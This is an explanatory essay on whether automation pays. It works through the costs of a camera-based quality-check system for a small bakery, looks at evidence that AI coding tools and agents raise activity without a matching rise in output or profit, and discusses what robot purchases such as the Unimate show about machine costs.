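Bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking the quality of food. In a small bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, a camera system that did all of this checking would save $14,400 a year, far less than a custom system would cost to develop and maintain. If bakeries shared a system that cost $100,000 a year, seven of them would roughly break even, and a hundred would pay $1,000 each. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected automation to spread faster if suppliers sold computer vision as a service to many firms. Otherwise they expected it to take decades, even if costs fell by 20 percent a year.

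General models have since made this kind of sharing routine. A bakery can now send photographs to a model that already describes pictures instead of training its own. If a picture takes 1,500 tokens at $3 per million, each check costs less than half a cent. The bakers spend 600 hours a year on checks. At ten seconds each, that is 216,000 checks, which would cost about $970 with the model. With $10,000 for cameras and software and $3,000 a year for maintenance, the system would pay for itself in about a year.

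That assumes the bakery can turn every saved second into lower wages. But the 600 hours are spread across five people's days, ten seconds at a time, and the bakery still needs all five people. If it can cut only a third of those hours from its payroll, it saves $4,800 a year, spends almost $4,000 of that on the system and needs about 12 years to recover the $10,000. The camera also can't detect milk that smells sour. Cheaper models have removed much of the fixed cost that Svanberg and colleagues measured, but it is still hard to separate one small task from the rest of a job.

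### More activity, but not always more profit

Studies of firms that already use AI have found a similar gap between doing a task faster and earning more. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The effect on cost depends on which result is counted. Suppose the tools add 10 percent to a programming team's costs. If releases rise by 30 percent but downloads stay the same, each release costs about 15 percent less and each download costs 10 percent more. Writing code was only one of the steps between an idea and a product that people want, and the others, such as deciding what to build, testing it and finding users, did not speed up as much.

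Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This does not establish that agents lose money, because profits may follow after firms have reorganized their work, firms may be passing the savings on to customers to stay competitive, and executives may not be able to tell how much of a year's profit came from AI.

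### What a purchase says about cost

An employer who buys a machine expects it to be worth more than its price, but that price may not cover the cost of making it. Unimation, which made the Unimate, did not earn a profit until 1975, so for years its customers paid less than the full cost of their robots. Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so its customers may also have paid less than the full cost of its AI models, although much of its spending went toward future models.

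A decision not to buy a machine is just as hard to interpret. A court may insist on a sworn translator, a hospital may fear a lawsuit, and a bakery may not know that a suitable program exists. None of these reasons shows that the machine costs more than the person. Published cases are also a biased sample, because companies are more eager to announce new installations than to announce that they have returned a robot.

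Repeat orders are better evidence than first orders that a machine is cheaper, because a returning buyer knows what it costs to repair, how long it sits idle and what mistakes it makes. General Motors started with one Unimate robot in 1961. In 1970, it put 28 robots on a single welding line in Lordstown, Ohio.
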